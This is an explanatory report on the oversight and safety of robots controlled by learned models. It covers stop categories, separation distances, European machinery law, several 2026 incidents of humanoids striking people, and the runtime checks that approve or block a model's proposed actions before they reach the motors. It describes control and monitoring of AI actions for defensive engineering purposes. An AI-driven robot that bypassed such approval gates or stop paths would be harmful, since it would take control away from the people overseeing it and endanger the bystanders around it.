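# Human oversight, action logs and liability for AI-driven robots working near people

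## Robots run by learned models, and the people around them

An embodied AI agent is a robot or vehicle in which a learned model chooses the actions, based on what the machine senses and what people tell it. Factory arms, wheeled delivery robots, humanoids and driverless cars can all be embodied AI agents. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey and colleagues, 2025) lists package delivery, security patrols in public places and care in homes for the elderly among the existing uses. It also describes the name as partly a marketing device to set recent products apart from ordinary robotics. Even so, these robots do differ from older industrial robots, which repeat a programmed path, usually behind a fence, where the people who come near them are trained employees. A robot with a learned model can work in a corridor or a shop, among patients, customers and children who never agreed to deal with it.

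Human oversight of such a robot means that people can permit its actions, stop them, take them over and review them afterward. This requires a stop button, a control link and an action log. The log is a time-stamped record of what the robot sensed, decided and did, and of every human intervention. Oversight also requires law to determine who is liable for harm when it fails. How effective these measures can be depends first on how the robot is built.

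### The layers of control

A hospital robot might be told to bring a box of samples to the laboratory. A planner, which is a large model trained on text and images, breaks the request into steps: drive to the ward desk, pick up the box, drive to the laboratory. A policy, which in robotics means a function from observations to actions, then turns the current step and the latest camera images into movements many times a second. Motor controllers, which are ordinary fixed programs, adjust the current until the measured speed or joint angle matches the one the policy commands. A separate safety controller, made of simple hardware and software with its own certification, can slow or stop the robot whatever the learned model commands.

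Designs divide the work between planner and policy differently. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) cites SayCan, which matches language commands to actions the robot can feasibly perform, Code as Policies, which writes control code from an instruction, and RT-2, which merges perception and control in one model. RT-2 is a vision-language-action model, which takes camera images and an instruction and outputs robot movements. Perlo and colleagues describe such models as applying next-token prediction, the method chatbots use to generate text, to control. If a separate planner writes out its steps, a person overseeing the robot can read "drive to the ward desk" and object before anything moves. A model that turns images directly into movements may not produce a written plan for that person to review.

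The separate safety controller follows an older idea, the Simplex architecture, in which a high-assurance controller can override a better-performing but less verified one. Engineers then have to prove only the smaller, high-assurance controller correct, but that controller works with very little information. A scanner that detects an object 40 cm ahead cannot distinguish a visitor from a linen cart, so the robot stops for both, and makers would like fewer needless stops. The chip designer Nvidia has announced a safety system for humanoids that interprets sensor data about hazards and lets the robot carry on when conditions are safe. In a July 2026 report in Mint, Nvidia's Amit Goel argued that the "safety brain" and the "functional brain" need to communicate often and with much more context. That may well reduce needless stops, but the more a safety function depends on interpreting a scene,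 the harder it is to verify.

### Why nobody can fully check a learned policy in advance

An engineer can list the conditions that a fixed box-stacking program distinguishes, test each branch, and trace a wrong movement to a line of code. A learned policy has no such list of conditions, because its behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers adjusted during training, and no single number represents "slow down near people". Testing every input is also impossible. Even a grey image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades per pixel, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with more than 24,000 digits.

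No one can say what a learned policy will do with an image that nobody has tried, even if the policy always gives the same output for the same input. Mint's contrast between "deterministic" industrial robots and "probabilistic" humanoids is therefore slightly off.

The remaining option is to test the robot on a sample of encounters. Suppose it passes people in a corridor 3,000 times without touching anyone. If the true chance of contact per passage is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)^3000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.001. At the usual 95% confidence, the trial therefore rules out only contact rates above roughly one in a thousand. A robot with that record that passes 200 people a day could still make contact with someone every five days on average.

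Even this modest result holds only if the trial resembled the hospital. Perlo and colleagues describe the "reality gap", the persistent difficulty of getting models developed in simulation to behave as intended in the physical world. They also argue that high autonomy and continuous learning strain existing methods of safety testing. Updating a robot's model in effect makes it a new robot, so evidence from before the update only partly applies.

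Engineers can prove narrower claims. Control barrier functions, for example, keep a robot's motion inside a region defined mathematically as safe. Such a proof can cover speed, distance and force if the sensor readings are correct, but it cannot establish that the policy will recognise a person lying on the floor as a person. Qin and colleagues describe autonomous robots generally as having verified low-level controllers with largely unverified layers above them.

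### Operators, supervisors, co-workers and bystanders

People near a robot differ in what they know about it and in what they can do to it.

| Person | What they know | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| Operator: gives the robot its tasks or drives it | The task, the controls, the robot's usual behaviour | Start, redirect, drive and stop it |
| Supervisor: has responsibility for watching one or more robots, on site or at a distance | The procedures, and whatever the cameras or their own eyes show | Stop it, answer its requests, take over where the equipment allows |
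| Co-worker: works beside it without being in charge of it | Its routes and habits, and the place of the stop button if training covered that | Keep clear, press the button, report faults |
| Bystander: neither operates nor supervises it | Often nothing, not even whether a person is steering | Step aside, shout, push it away, press a button if one is visible and in reach |

The same person can have different roles at different times. A nurse who sends a robot on an errand is its operator for that moment and a co-worker for the rest of the shift. The person in danger can't always stop the robot. Infobae's *Cinco casos en los que un robot atacó a un humano* (2026) describes an accident at Tesla's factory in Austin, Texas, in which an industrial robot for moving aluminium parts pinned a software engineer, and another worker had to press the emergency stop. In a shop in Saratov, Russia, a customer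 shoved a robot that had not returned his handshake. The robot began to kick and flail towards him, and two employees had to restrain it.

### Five forms of human authority

Approval before action means that the robot may not begin until a person has agreed. This works for tasks but hardly at all for individual movements, because a policy that issued ten commands a second would need 600 approvals a minute. A person therefore approves a task such as "carry the box to the laboratory", but not each turn and reach along the way.

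With approval on escalation, the robot acts by itself in ordinary cases but passes particular decisions to a person and waits for approval. The benefit is that this saves human attention, but it depends on some part of the system detecting that a case is doubtful. If a policy errs without any sign of doubt, the robot will act without requesting approval.

Interruption halts or slows a movement already under way, but it does not determine what happens next. It is the only form of authority that a bystander can realistically hold, because the person needs only to see the danger and reach a control, not to understand why the robot is acting as it is. A protective stop, which the robot's own safety functions trigger when someone comes too close, has a similar effect but is not human authority in this sense, because engineers made the decision long before, when they designed the robot.

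In a takeover, a person directly controls the robot's movements. This requires skill, a good enough view and a working link to the robot. The person now decides the robot's next movement, which matters in deciding who is to blame if that movement hurts someone.

Review afterwards relies on the action log. People use the log to reconstruct what happened, then change the robot's software, route or permissions. Review comes too late to protect anyone already hurt, but it is the only one of the five that can deal with a fault nobody noticed at the time.

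Qin and colleagues place human override in a layer outside the agent, together with the checks on its actions. This separation is useful because a stop command that had to pass through the learned model would depend on the component it was meant to correct.

### Where the robots are, and the incidents of 2026

Humanoid robots have only begun to enter industry. According to Mint's July report, robots from the Oregon company Agility work inside a Plexiglas cage in an auto-parts factory. Wheeled robots are closer to the public. The company Cobot, for example, is developing robots with arms that can push carts in hospitals at walking speed.

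Humanoids that meet the public directly mostly work as entertainers. The China Newsweek (中国新闻周刊) article *5岁女童被踢掉4颗牙，运营方回应：是宇树机器人* (2026) cites an estimate that China's robot rental market was worth about 1 billion yuan in 2025 and would pass 10 billion in 2026. An amusement park's operations manager told the magazine that anyone who can afford a robot can enter the business, and that operators do not know what counts as compliance because the industry has no common standard.

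The best-known accident of the year happened in June at an amusement park in Urumqi, in the Chinese region of Xinjiang. A G1, a humanoid robot weighing about 35 kg and made by the Hangzhou firm Unitree, did a spinning kick during a martial arts show and hit a boy in the stomach. Many children were standing close to the robot, with no barrier between them. NDTV's *Humanoid Robot In Clown Wig Roundhouse Kicks Child In China, Video Viral* cites a Chinese newspaper's account that the child had no serious injury and that his mother found the staff slow to react. The parents also claimed that employees were steering the robot, according to RT en Español's *Robot humanoide golpea a un niño con una brutal patada voladora* (2026). This claim remains unconfirmed, since RT is a Russian state outlet and was reporting only one side's allegation.

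Earlier in the year, staff had to remove a similar Unitree robot from a restaurant in California after it moved erratically at an event that Disney organised, Infobae reports. In February, a humanoid about 1.6 m tall left its preset path in a Chengdu shopping centre and knocked over an elderly spectator, bruising them, according to China Newsweek. On 21 March, a Unitree robot hit a young boy in the face as it spun round at a show in Shaanxi province, according to Mint's *When humanoid robot fell during Kung Fu China demo*.

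In July, makers of humanoid robots said they knew of no one seriously hurt or killed by one. A case that drew wide attention the following month weakens that claim. In November 2025, a show robot at the science museum in Xiangyang kicked a five-year-old girl in the face. She lost four teeth and needed three stitches, which most people would call serious. The museum said the operator had misjudged the safe distance and made a control error. A marketing manager at the company that ran the robot identified it as a Unitree product. The family repeatedly asked for the operator's qualifications and training records, but nobody produced them.

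More cases have followed. Khaama Press' *Humanoid Robot Kicks Engineer During Live Demonstration in China, Raising Safety Concerns* describes a humanoid kicking the remote control out of the hands of the engineer who was steering it. He recovered the controller and regained command, but for some seconds he could not use it to interrupt the robot. At IROS 2026, a large robotics conference, a G1 kicked a small hopping drone out of the demonstration area. Libero's *Il calcio improvviso e il drone che vola via* points out that viewers cannot tell from the footage whether an operator, the robot's software or a balance reflex caused the kick. In Cologne, police seized a small Unitree humanoid after an alleged sexual assault on a 16-year-old girl on 11 October. They were still examining whether someone had steered it live or programmed it beforehand, according to RadarOnline's *German Teen Allegedly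 Sexually Assaulted By Remote-Controlled Robot* (2026), a tabloid account that quotes the police. A humanoid can also be a hazard simply by falling. On 22 October, Unitree's new H2-X fell during a flip and lost part of a leg.

Infobae attributes episodes of this kind to technical faults or programming errors, not to a decision by the machine. That is plausible, but the article gives the cause of one of its cases as unknown. Hardly any of these reports establish whether the harmful movement came from a human command, a fixed choreography or a learned model. They are therefore poor evidence of how often learned models produce bad actions, but better evidence of missing barriers, staff who reacted slowly, operators with little training, and the difficulty of finding out afterwards who or what was in control.

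### The European timetable

The European Union's main law on the design of such machines is the Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), which excludes ordinary motor vehicles but covers robots like the one in the hospital. It applies from 20 January 2027, and DGUV's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*, a notice from the German accident insurers, confirms that there will be no transitional phase in which manufacturers can choose between it and the older Machinery Directive. The EU's AI Act would have added its own requirements for high-risk systems, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, moved machinery to another part of that Act's annex, so that only Articles 6(1), 60a and 102 to 112 still apply directly to high-risk AI in machines. The Commission must instead write the substance of those requirements, including human oversight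 and logging, into the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under a power in the law itself. The official text requires these acts to apply by 2 August 2028, although Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a law firm's summary, gives that date as the deadline for adopting them. The effect of the change will depend on these acts, which the Commission has yet to adopt. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation's general safety requirements hold in full, as EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) notes.

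### The hospital case

In a hypothetical case, a 90 kg wheeled delivery robot with one arm drives along a hospital corridor at 1.0 m/s. A vision-language-action model directs its movements, and a separate safety controller can stop the robot. A supervisor employed by an outside firm watches it remotely. The robot strikes and injures a visitor.

The robot's kinetic energy is 45 joules (½ × 90 kg × (1.0 m/s)²), about that of a 4.6 kg weight that has fallen one metre. Its mass makes the collision matter even though it moves at walking speed and lacks a crushing grip, the features Cobot's founder Brad Porter cites in defence of hospital robots.

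Four organisations are involved with the robot. The manufacturer placed it on the market under its name, and the integrator adapted it to the building and the task. The hospital is the deployer, the organisation that uses the robot on its premises. The supervision firm is contracted to oversee the robot by video link and has no staff in the corridor. The visitor is a bystander who has had no instruction about the robot and does not know that anyone is watching it. She cannot tell whether the movement that hit her came from the model, the remote supervisor or a failed sensor.

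## Emergency stops, protective stops and safe states

The robot in the hospital corridor can stop in two ways before it reaches the visitor. Its safety controller can trigger a protective stop when a scanner detects her, or someone can trigger an emergency stop by pressing the red button on its body. The robot keeps moving for most of the time either stop takes.

### From trigger to standstill

A safety scanner sweeps a laser beam across the area ahead and sends the safety controller a steady signal while that area is clear. When something enters, the signal stops. The emergency stop button works similarly: pressing it opens a circuit that is normally closed. A cut cable also interrupts the signal or circuit, so the robot stops just as it would if a person were in the way. The European Union's Machinery Regulation applies this principle to protective devices by requiring that, if one of their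 components is missing or fails, the machine must not start or its moving parts must stop.

The safety controller usually reads each signal on two separate channels, so that it still detects a stop command if one contact welds shut. It then acts on the motor drives, many of which have a "safe torque off" input that blocks the current pulses turning the motor. The motor stops pushing, but the robot keeps rolling until something slows it. Springs typically close a robot's brakes and an electric current holds them open, so they close when the power fails.

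After an emergency stop, the button stays latched. Under the Regulation, someone must release it deliberately, and the release may only permit a restart, not cause one. After a protective stop, however, a machine in automatic mode may restart by itself if this creates no hazard. Otherwise, staff would have to reset a corridor robot after every passer-by. An automatic restart could be dangerous after a collision, because the person hit may be lying beside the wheels, outside the scanner's view, while the area ahead is clear. A sensible design therefore distinguishes contact from proximity and keeps the robot still after contact until someone has checked around it.

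### Stop categories 0, 1 and 2

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, distinguishes three stop categories by what happens to the motors' power.

| Category | Power to the motors | In the hospital robot | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Goes off at once | The wheels lose torque and the spring brakes close | Nothing controls the braking, so the robot may skid or its load may shift |
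| 1 | Stays on for controlled braking, then goes off at standstill | The drives slow the wheels, then lose torque | The drives must keep working until the robot stands still |
| 2 | Stays on after standstill | The robot waits under power, ready to continue | A fault could set it moving again |

An emergency stop must be category 0 or 1. Category 2 suits a robot that pauses for a passer-by and then drives on. The Machinery Regulation makes a similar distinction without using these category numbers. After a normal stop, the machine must cut the energy supply to the motors concerned. If an operational stop leaves the supply on, the machine must monitor and maintain the standstill.

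A category 1 stop may well be the better emergency stop for a robot carrying glass sample tubes. A category 0 stop depends on the fewest working parts, but motors can often brake a robot more smoothly than its mechanical brakes can, and an arm without brakes drops when it loses torque. The Regulation requires that no moving part or object held by the machine fall or fly off.

### How reliable a stop must be

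ISO 13849-1, the standard for safety-related control systems, grades safety functions from performance level a, the lowest, to level e. The grade depends mainly on the average rate of dangerous failures, which stop the function from working when needed. Level d covers rates of at least 10⁻⁷ but less than 10⁻⁶ per hour, and level c covers rates from 10⁻⁶ up to 3 × 10⁻⁶ per hour.

At the upper limit of level d, a robot that runs all year, or 8,760 hours, would lose its protective stop about once in 114 years. A fleet of 1,000 would have almost nine such failures a year. Most would hurt nobody, because an injury also requires someone to step in front of the robot before a self-test or an inspection finds the fault.

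The performance level describes how often a safety function fails, not whether it was the right function. A level d scanner that sweeps a horizontal plane 20 cm above the floor will reliably detect legs but miss the head of someone leaning over the robot from the side.

ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, was revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot itself and Part 2 its installation in a particular application. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, written by a member of the responsible ISO committee, explains that the old edition generally required safety-related control functions to meet performance level d with a two-channel structure. Part 2 now lists almost every conceivable safety function with its own default level. Designers can depart from a default after a more comprehensive risk assessment. IBF calls the annex with these levels informative,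 but the switch maker IDEC lists an annex on the performance of safety functions as normative, which means that anyone claiming to follow the standard must comply with it. A designer who wants to depart from a default would first have to find out whether the annex is binding.

By default, the protective stop has level d but the emergency stop has only level c, so the button is allowed to fail more often than the scanner. This is probably because people depend more on the protective stop, which may have to work dozens of times a day for people who do not know they need it, while the emergency stop is needed only on the rare occasions when other measures have failed. The standard also requires a reduced-speed function, at level d, that holds the robot to 250 mm/s or less. *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview published by the automation company KEBA, adds that larger robots must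 have safe speed monitoring when a person moves them by hand control at reduced speed.

Part 1 of the standard has also grown. According to Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content*, written from a robot maker's point of view, it now requires more than 20 safety functions, up from a few in the 2011 edition, and every manufacturer will probably have gaps to close. One addition is the normal stop, used for instance at the end of a shift. IBF says it is partly meant to keep people from misusing the emergency stop as an off switch. The new edition also separates very weak robots, Class I, from all others. ELE Times gives the limits for Class I as under 10 kg, 250 mm/s and 50 newtons. The control functions of Class I robots usually need only level b.

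None of this applies directly to the hospital robot. Part 1, ISO's *Robotics* (2025), excludes healthcare robots, service robots open to the public, and the hazards of robots moving on mobile platforms. Part 2 also does not apply where the public has access (ISO, 2025). An engineer can still borrow the standard's methods, but has to justify them for patients and children because the standard assumes working adults.

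Since 7 September 2026, a manufacturer that follows the new edition has had a presumption of conformity with the corresponding parts of the old Machinery Directive, but the Machinery Regulation replaces that Directive only four and a half months after that date.

### Why the stop path bypasses the learned model

Engineers can calculate a failure rate for a stop circuit because they know how often relays, sensors and processors fail, and because two channels with self-tests catch most single faults. They have no comparable data for a vision-language-action model. Its errors depend on what is in front of the camera, and the same scene can produce the same error every time.

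Testing can't fill the gap because it would take too long. By the same reasoning as for the 3,000 corridor passages, showing with 95% confidence that a function fails less than once in a million hours takes about three million hours without a failure, or 342 years for a single robot.

A stop needs its own sensors and logic, because one that relied on the model would fail whenever the model did, for instance if it didn't recognise a visitor. *A Testbed for Evaluation of Speed and Separation Monitoring* (Szabo, Shackleford and colleagues, 2012) describes such an arrangement at NIST, the US standards institute. Laser scanners measured the position and speed of people and anything else that moved. A separate system calculated the necessary distance from the robot and sent the robot's controller commands to stop or restart. That system needed the robot's reported position and speed, but no information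 about the robot's task.

The Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to set the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the robot nor its operators may change settings in a way that could create a hazard, even while the machine is learning. The learned model may still slow the robot early for people, and software may check the model's proposed actions before they reach the motors. Both can make protective stops rarer, but the protective stop must work without them.

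### How much room a stop needs

The protective separation distance is the smallest gap between robot and person at which the robot can still come to rest before they touch. To derive it, suppose that the scanner detects a person walking straight towards the robot. For a reaction time T_r, the sensor and controller process the signal while the robot continues at its speed v_r, covering v_r × T_r. It then brakes for a time T_s and covers a stopping distance S_s. The person keeps walking at speed v_h during both periods and covers v_h × (T_r + T_s). The gap has to hold all three movements, plus two allowances:

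S = v_h(T_r + T_s) + v_r T_r + S_s + C + Z

C, the intrusion distance, is how far a part of the body, such as an outstretched hand, can enter the sensing area before the sensor detects it. Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot. The formula comes from ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification for robots that share a workspace with people, which ISO has largely merged into ISO 10218. *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency* (Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues, 2021) explains its terms and gives the usual walking speed of 1.6 m/s. Designers can use fixed worst-case values or continuously recalculate the separation distance from measured speeds.

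In the hospital, v_r is 1.0 m/s, T_r is 0.1 s and T_s is 0.4 s. If the robot brakes at a constant rate, its average speed while braking is half its initial speed, an approximation that *LiDAR-Based Maintenance of a Safe Distance* also uses. S_s is therefore 0.5 × 1.0 × 0.4 = 0.2 m. The robot travels another 0.1 m before it starts braking, and the visitor moves 1.6 × 0.5 = 0.8 m. The total before adding C and Z is 1.1 m, most of which is the visitor's movement.

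If the scanner doesn't react, a nurse has to press the button, and both parties keep moving until she does. If she takes 1.5 s to notice the danger and press, this adds (1.6 + 1.0) × 1.5 = 3.9 m and raises the distance to 5.0 m. The 1.5 s is an assumption, and someone who isn't already watching would probably need longer.

| | Visitor walks towards the robot | Visitor stands still |
|---|---|---|
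| Protective stop | 1.1 m | 0.3 m |
| Emergency stop after 1.5 s | 5.0 m | 1.8 m |

A manual stop can therefore prevent a collision only if someone with the button within reach sees the danger when the robot is still several metres away. If a person steps out of a doorway two metres ahead of the robot, nobody can press the button in time. The button is more useful when harm has begun and would otherwise continue, as when the robot in Austin pinned an engineer and a colleague had to stop it. It can also stop a robot that is behaving strangely before it reaches anyone.

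The automatic stop has limits too. On a wet floor where the wheels can brake at only 1.5 m/s², instead of the 2.5 m/s² in the example, the required distance grows from 1.1 m to almost 1.7 m. And if the visitor comes out of a side door 0.8 m away, the robot can't stop in time even with a perfect scanner. It should therefore slow down before blind corners. At 0.3 m/s, with the original braking, the required distance shrinks to 0.4 m.

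The gap is measured from the part of the robot nearest to the person, which may be its arm. *Safety considerations for autonomous, modular robotics in aerospace manufacturing* therefore calculates the whole volume that the moving robot could sweep through while stopping, including its tool and anything attached to it. An arm that reaches forward with a tray takes up part of the 1.1 m even if the robot's base hasn't moved.

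Large safety distances slow work down, so researchers try to shrink them. Himmelsbach and colleagues note that most systems stop for a driverless cart just as they would for a person, and they propose shorter distances for machines. Their thermal cameras could detect a person up to 4 m away. This seems promising in a factory, but they also found that clothing weakens the heat signal, and many people in hospitals are under blankets. Mistaking a person for a cart removes part of that person's protection, while the opposite mistake wastes a few seconds.

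*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* uses deep learning to locate people, so that the robot can move at the highest speed their distance allows. This is a real gain, because many workplaces otherwise limit the robot permanently to a speed suited to the worst possible collision. But it also makes the robot's safety stop depend on a learned model, so if the network overlooks a person, the robot speeds up.

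### When the robot may touch people

In a hospital corridor 2.4 m wide, a robot that halted whenever anyone came within 1.1 m could hardly pass a person, so designers may accept that contact will sometimes occur and limit its effects instead. ISO 10218 calls this power and force limiting. IBF Solutions explains that Part 2 limits both force, which matters most when a broad surface such as the robot's arm strikes someone, and pressure, which matters most at edges and tools. A force of 100 newtons spread over 50 cm² produces a pressure of 2 N/cm², while the same force on an edge of 1 cm² produces 100 N/cm².

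The standard also distinguishes contact in which the person can move away from contact that clamps them. A simple spring model illustrates the difference. If the body and the robot's cover together act like a spring of stiffness k, the highest force in the collision is

F = v√(μk)

where v is the speed at impact and μ is the effective mass. For a robot of mass m_r and a person of mass m_h who is free to move, μ = m_r m_h / (m_r + m_h). With a 90 kg robot and a 75 kg visitor, μ is 41 kg. If k is 25,000 N/m, an assumed value, the force at 1.0 m/s is about 1,000 newtons. If she stands against a wall, she can't move away, μ rises to the robot's full 90 kg and the force to 1,500 newtons.

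Reducing speed is the most direct way to lower these figures, because force in this model is proportional to speed. At 0.25 m/s, the force on the free visitor falls to about 250 newtons. A softer cover helps less, because making the contact four times as yielding only halves the force. These numbers are rough, and approval requires measurement. The contents list of Part 2, published by the Slovak standards office ÚNMS SR, shows a separate clause on verifying the biomechanical limits.

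Clamping also changes what counts as a safe state. If the robot has pressed the visitor against the wall, a category 0 stop removes the motor torque, but the brakes then hold the robot in place and keep her trapped. To free her, the robot must back away or have brakes that a nurse can release. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to trigger or permit certain protective movements where necessary, and it requires the instructions to explain how to free a person quickly and gently.

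Contact limits and separation monitoring can be combined. Himmelsbach and colleagues describe a proposal by Lucci and others in which the robot slows as a person approaches and stops only on contact. This is probably the most practical arrangement for a corridor, provided the slow speed is low enough to be safe for the frailest person likely to be there.

### The European rule on emergency stops

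Section 1.2.4.3 of Annex III to the Machinery Regulation requires a machine to have one or more emergency stop devices, so that people can avert actual or impending danger. The controls must be easy to identify, see and reach. They must stop the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks, and work at all times, whatever mode the machine is in, including a robot's learning or maintenance mode.

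The section also describes emergency stops as a backup to other safeguards and "not a substitute for them". The 5.0 m in the hospital example shows why a manufacturer can't omit the scanner and argue that a nurse could always press the button.

Portable machinery that a person holds or guides by hand is exempt. So is machinery on which an emergency stop would not lessen the risk, either because it would not shorten the stopping time or because it would not allow the special measures that the danger requires.

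Under section 3.3.3, none of section 1.2.4, including the emergency-stop rule, applies to a mobile robot's travelling function. On this wording, the hospital robot's arm needs an emergency stop, while its wheels come under separate requirements for slowing, stopping and holding still. An autonomous mobile machine must also work in an enclosed zone, detect people and obstacles nearby, or do both, depending on the risk assessment. Nobody can fence off a hospital corridor, so in practice the robot must be able to detect people and obstacles. A manufacturer would still be unwise to build an emergency stop that halts only the arm, because a bystander who presses it will expect the whole machine to stop.

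### Robots that fall when the power goes

All of this depends on a robot staying where it is when it loses power. A two-legged robot often falls instead, because its motors must make constant small corrections to keep it upright. Michele Silva of the engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warned in Mint's July report that a humanoid that loses power "can fall over and crush you". Some humanoids now weigh nearly 200 pounds (about 90 kg).

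If an 80 kg humanoid falls and its centre of mass drops by 0.8 m, it releases about 630 joules, fourteen times the 45 joules of the hospital delivery robot at full speed. A robot 1.7 m tall that toppled like a rigid pole would hit the floor with its head at about 7 m/s. Spring brakes could make this worse, because they lock the joints and so make the robot fall more like a pole. Falling also extends the danger zone by roughly the robot's height, so a stop that topples the robot could endanger a child two metres away who was safe from its movements.

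A category 0 stop can therefore cause the injury it is supposed to prevent. A category 2 stop leaves the robot standing under power, but safety depends on its balance control, which is far more complicated than a relay and may itself be a learned policy. A category 1 stop, in which the robot kneels or sits before the power goes off, seems the best compromise. However, the motors must work for another second or more, and the stop will fail if the original fault was in a leg or the battery.

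Manufacturers have tried several ways to solve the problem. David Reger, founder of the German company Neura, told Mint that its 176-pound humanoid tries to recover its balance when it detects a fault such as an unresponsive knee. If that fails, he said, it collapses onto itself like an imploding building. This should reduce the area at risk, but it would do little to protect someone standing at the robot's feet. The description is also the maker's and comes without test results.

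Dexmate builds its robots on wheeled bases instead of legs. The base holds the battery and electronics, which lowers the centre of mass and keeps the robot standing when the power is cut. Agility uses a Plexiglas cage to keep people away from its robots. Wheels and cages are the more convincing solutions today because neither requires a failing robot to act correctly, but they give up much of the reason for building a humanoid.

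Several general requirements of European law apply to falling humanoids, though no section is specific to them. Machines must be stable enough not to overturn or fall, a power failure must not create a hazardous situation, and an emergency stop must not add new risks. A humanoid that topples when someone presses its emergency stop would have difficulty meeting any of these. The manufacturer might invoke the exception for emergency stops that don't lessen the risk, but would probably fail if a controlled kneel was feasible. Under Annex III, if the state of the art puts an objective out of reach, the design must come as close to it as possible, which leaves considerable room for argument about what is possible for a walking robot.

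ISO is developing a dedicated standard, ISO 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, for robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Existing standards don't cover them. According to BSI, the British standards body, ISO 3691-4 on driverless industrial trucks excludes such machines, ISO 10218 doesn't deal with the risks of mobility, and ISO 13482 on service robots doesn't cover industrial sites. ISS's *Robotics — Part 1*, a page from the Serbian standards institute, shows a working draft in June 2025. ISO has since moved the text to the committee-draft stage, at which national bodies comment on it. DIN's *Robotics*, a notice from the German standards institute, records that a project to adopt it as a European standard began in March 2026. Mint's report gives mid-2028 as the expected date for an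 ISO standard on the subject.

Even then, the standard will apply only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, and it will not cover robots whose travel a person controls entirely by remote. The martial arts robot in Urumqi would fall outside the standard simply because it had an audience. A separate second part is planned on fitting such robots to particular applications.

Koetsier (2026), in *Humanoid Robots Are Leaving Safety Cages. Proving Actual Safety Is Harder*, expects humanoids to leave their cages within 18 months, by around April 2028. If that forecast and the standard's schedule both hold, the first uncaged humanoids will work for at least two or three months without a finished standard of their own. But forecasts of this kind are often too early, and a short delay would close the gap. Sárosi (2025), in *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday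 Life*, reviewed 121 studies and also found that standards lag behind the technology. Most of the studies dealt with physical safety, and fewer with standardisation.

### Wireless stops and lost signals

A button on a moving robot is hard to press, so many robots have a wireless stop on a handheld unit. If the unit sent a signal only when someone pressed the button, a flat battery or a thick wall could disable it without anyone noticing. In a safer design, the unit repeatedly sends a message that all is well, and the robot stops if none arrives within a set time.

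The Machinery Regulation requires remote-controlled mobile machinery to stop automatically and immediately if the driver loses control, or if the machinery receives a stop signal, detects a fault in a safety-related part, or detects no validation signal within a specified time. For wireless control generally, a failed or faulty connection must not lead to a hazardous situation.

The waiting time is a compromise. When the visitor and the hospital robot approach each other at a combined 2.6 m/s, a half-second wait adds 1.3 m to the separation distance. But if the wait is very short, the robot will stop at every brief loss of radio contact, for example near lifts. Staff who see ten pointless stops a day may start looking for ways to defeat the function.

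When the humanoid kicked the remote control out of its engineer's hands, the unit could have gone on sending valid messages from the floor, so a working link doesn't prove that anyone is in control. An enabling device deals with this case. It is a switch that the operator must hold in a middle position, and the robot stops if they let go or clench their hand in fright. ISO 10218 requires one under certain conditions and gives it the same default level d as the protective stop. For a humanoid, though, letting go must not simply cut the power, because the robot may fall on the operator.

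Where several robots work together, a nurse could also press a working stop button and stop the wrong robot. Under the Regulation, each remote control must clearly identify the machine it commands, and the machine may respond only to the remote controls intended for it.

If the hospital robot loses its signal and stops promptly in a fire doorway or across the entrance to an operating theatre, it may still block an evacuation or a patient's bed. A safe state can therefore depend on where the robot is as well as whether it is moving. One solution is to let the robot roll slowly to the side of the corridor after losing contact, with its scanner and safety controller still active. This is acceptable only if both work entirely on board, because whatever cut the robot's signal may also have disabled the supervisor's remote stop.

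## Software checks between the model and the motors

A safety controller can stop the hospital robot before it hits a visitor, but it can't detect whether the robot has entered a closed ward or picked up the wrong patient's medicine. A runtime check is software that addresses such errors by examining each action the model proposes, before or during execution, and allowing, changing, refusing or escalating it. It uses far more information than the safety controller but offers weaker guarantees.

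### From proposal to movement

In the design by Qin and colleagues, the model has to request a capability, which is a packaged skill such as grasping an object. It can't command the motors directly. Each capability has a manifest that states what must be true before it starts, what permission it requires, how risky it is and how to reverse it.

Suppose the hospital robot's planner requests "drive to the laboratory at 1.0 m/s". An admission step first checks that this capability exists, that someone has registered it for this building and that the robot has permission to use it. This step rejects a request to ride a lift if nobody has authorised the robot to use the lifts. The software can also defer a request, for example until the cleaners have finished.

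A second step compares the details of the request with the rules in force at that place and time. It has four possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Effect | Example in the hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | The request proceeds unchanged | The corridor is empty at night |
| Modify | The software changes the request to fit the rules, and it proceeds | In visiting hours, the software cuts the speed to 0.5 m/s |
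| Deny | The request ends, and the model must plan again | The route crosses an isolation ward |
| Escalate | A person decides | The box contains a controlled drug |

While the robot is moving, a watcher compares its speed, force, progress and surroundings with what the rules permit. The watcher can let the action continue, pause it, stop it, roll it back to an earlier safe state or hand control to a person. If a visitor steps into the robot's path, a pause may be enough. If the gripper has failed three times to secure a box, the robot should probably hand control to a person. Without a watcher, the software would check only the plan, and a speed approved for an empty corridor would remain approved after a child ran in.

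A pause of this kind comes from ordinary software and doesn't replace the certified protective stop. The software adds little delay. Qin and colleagues found that the two steps before movement took less than a microsecond in 99% of cases. They estimate that messages between programs on a real robot would typically add 100 to 500 microseconds per call. The hospital robot travels at most half a millimetre in that time.

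### Why there can be only one channel

A check cannot stop a command that bypasses it, so Qin and colleagues let the motors accept commands only from the check's output. They prove that, under this condition, no command can move the robot without approval.

The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a command reached the motors without the software's approval. It had to go through the check, because no other route exists. If the admission step had rejected the capability, the request would have ended there. If the second step had denied or escalated the request, it would have gone to a rejection log or a person. In neither case could the command have reached the motors.

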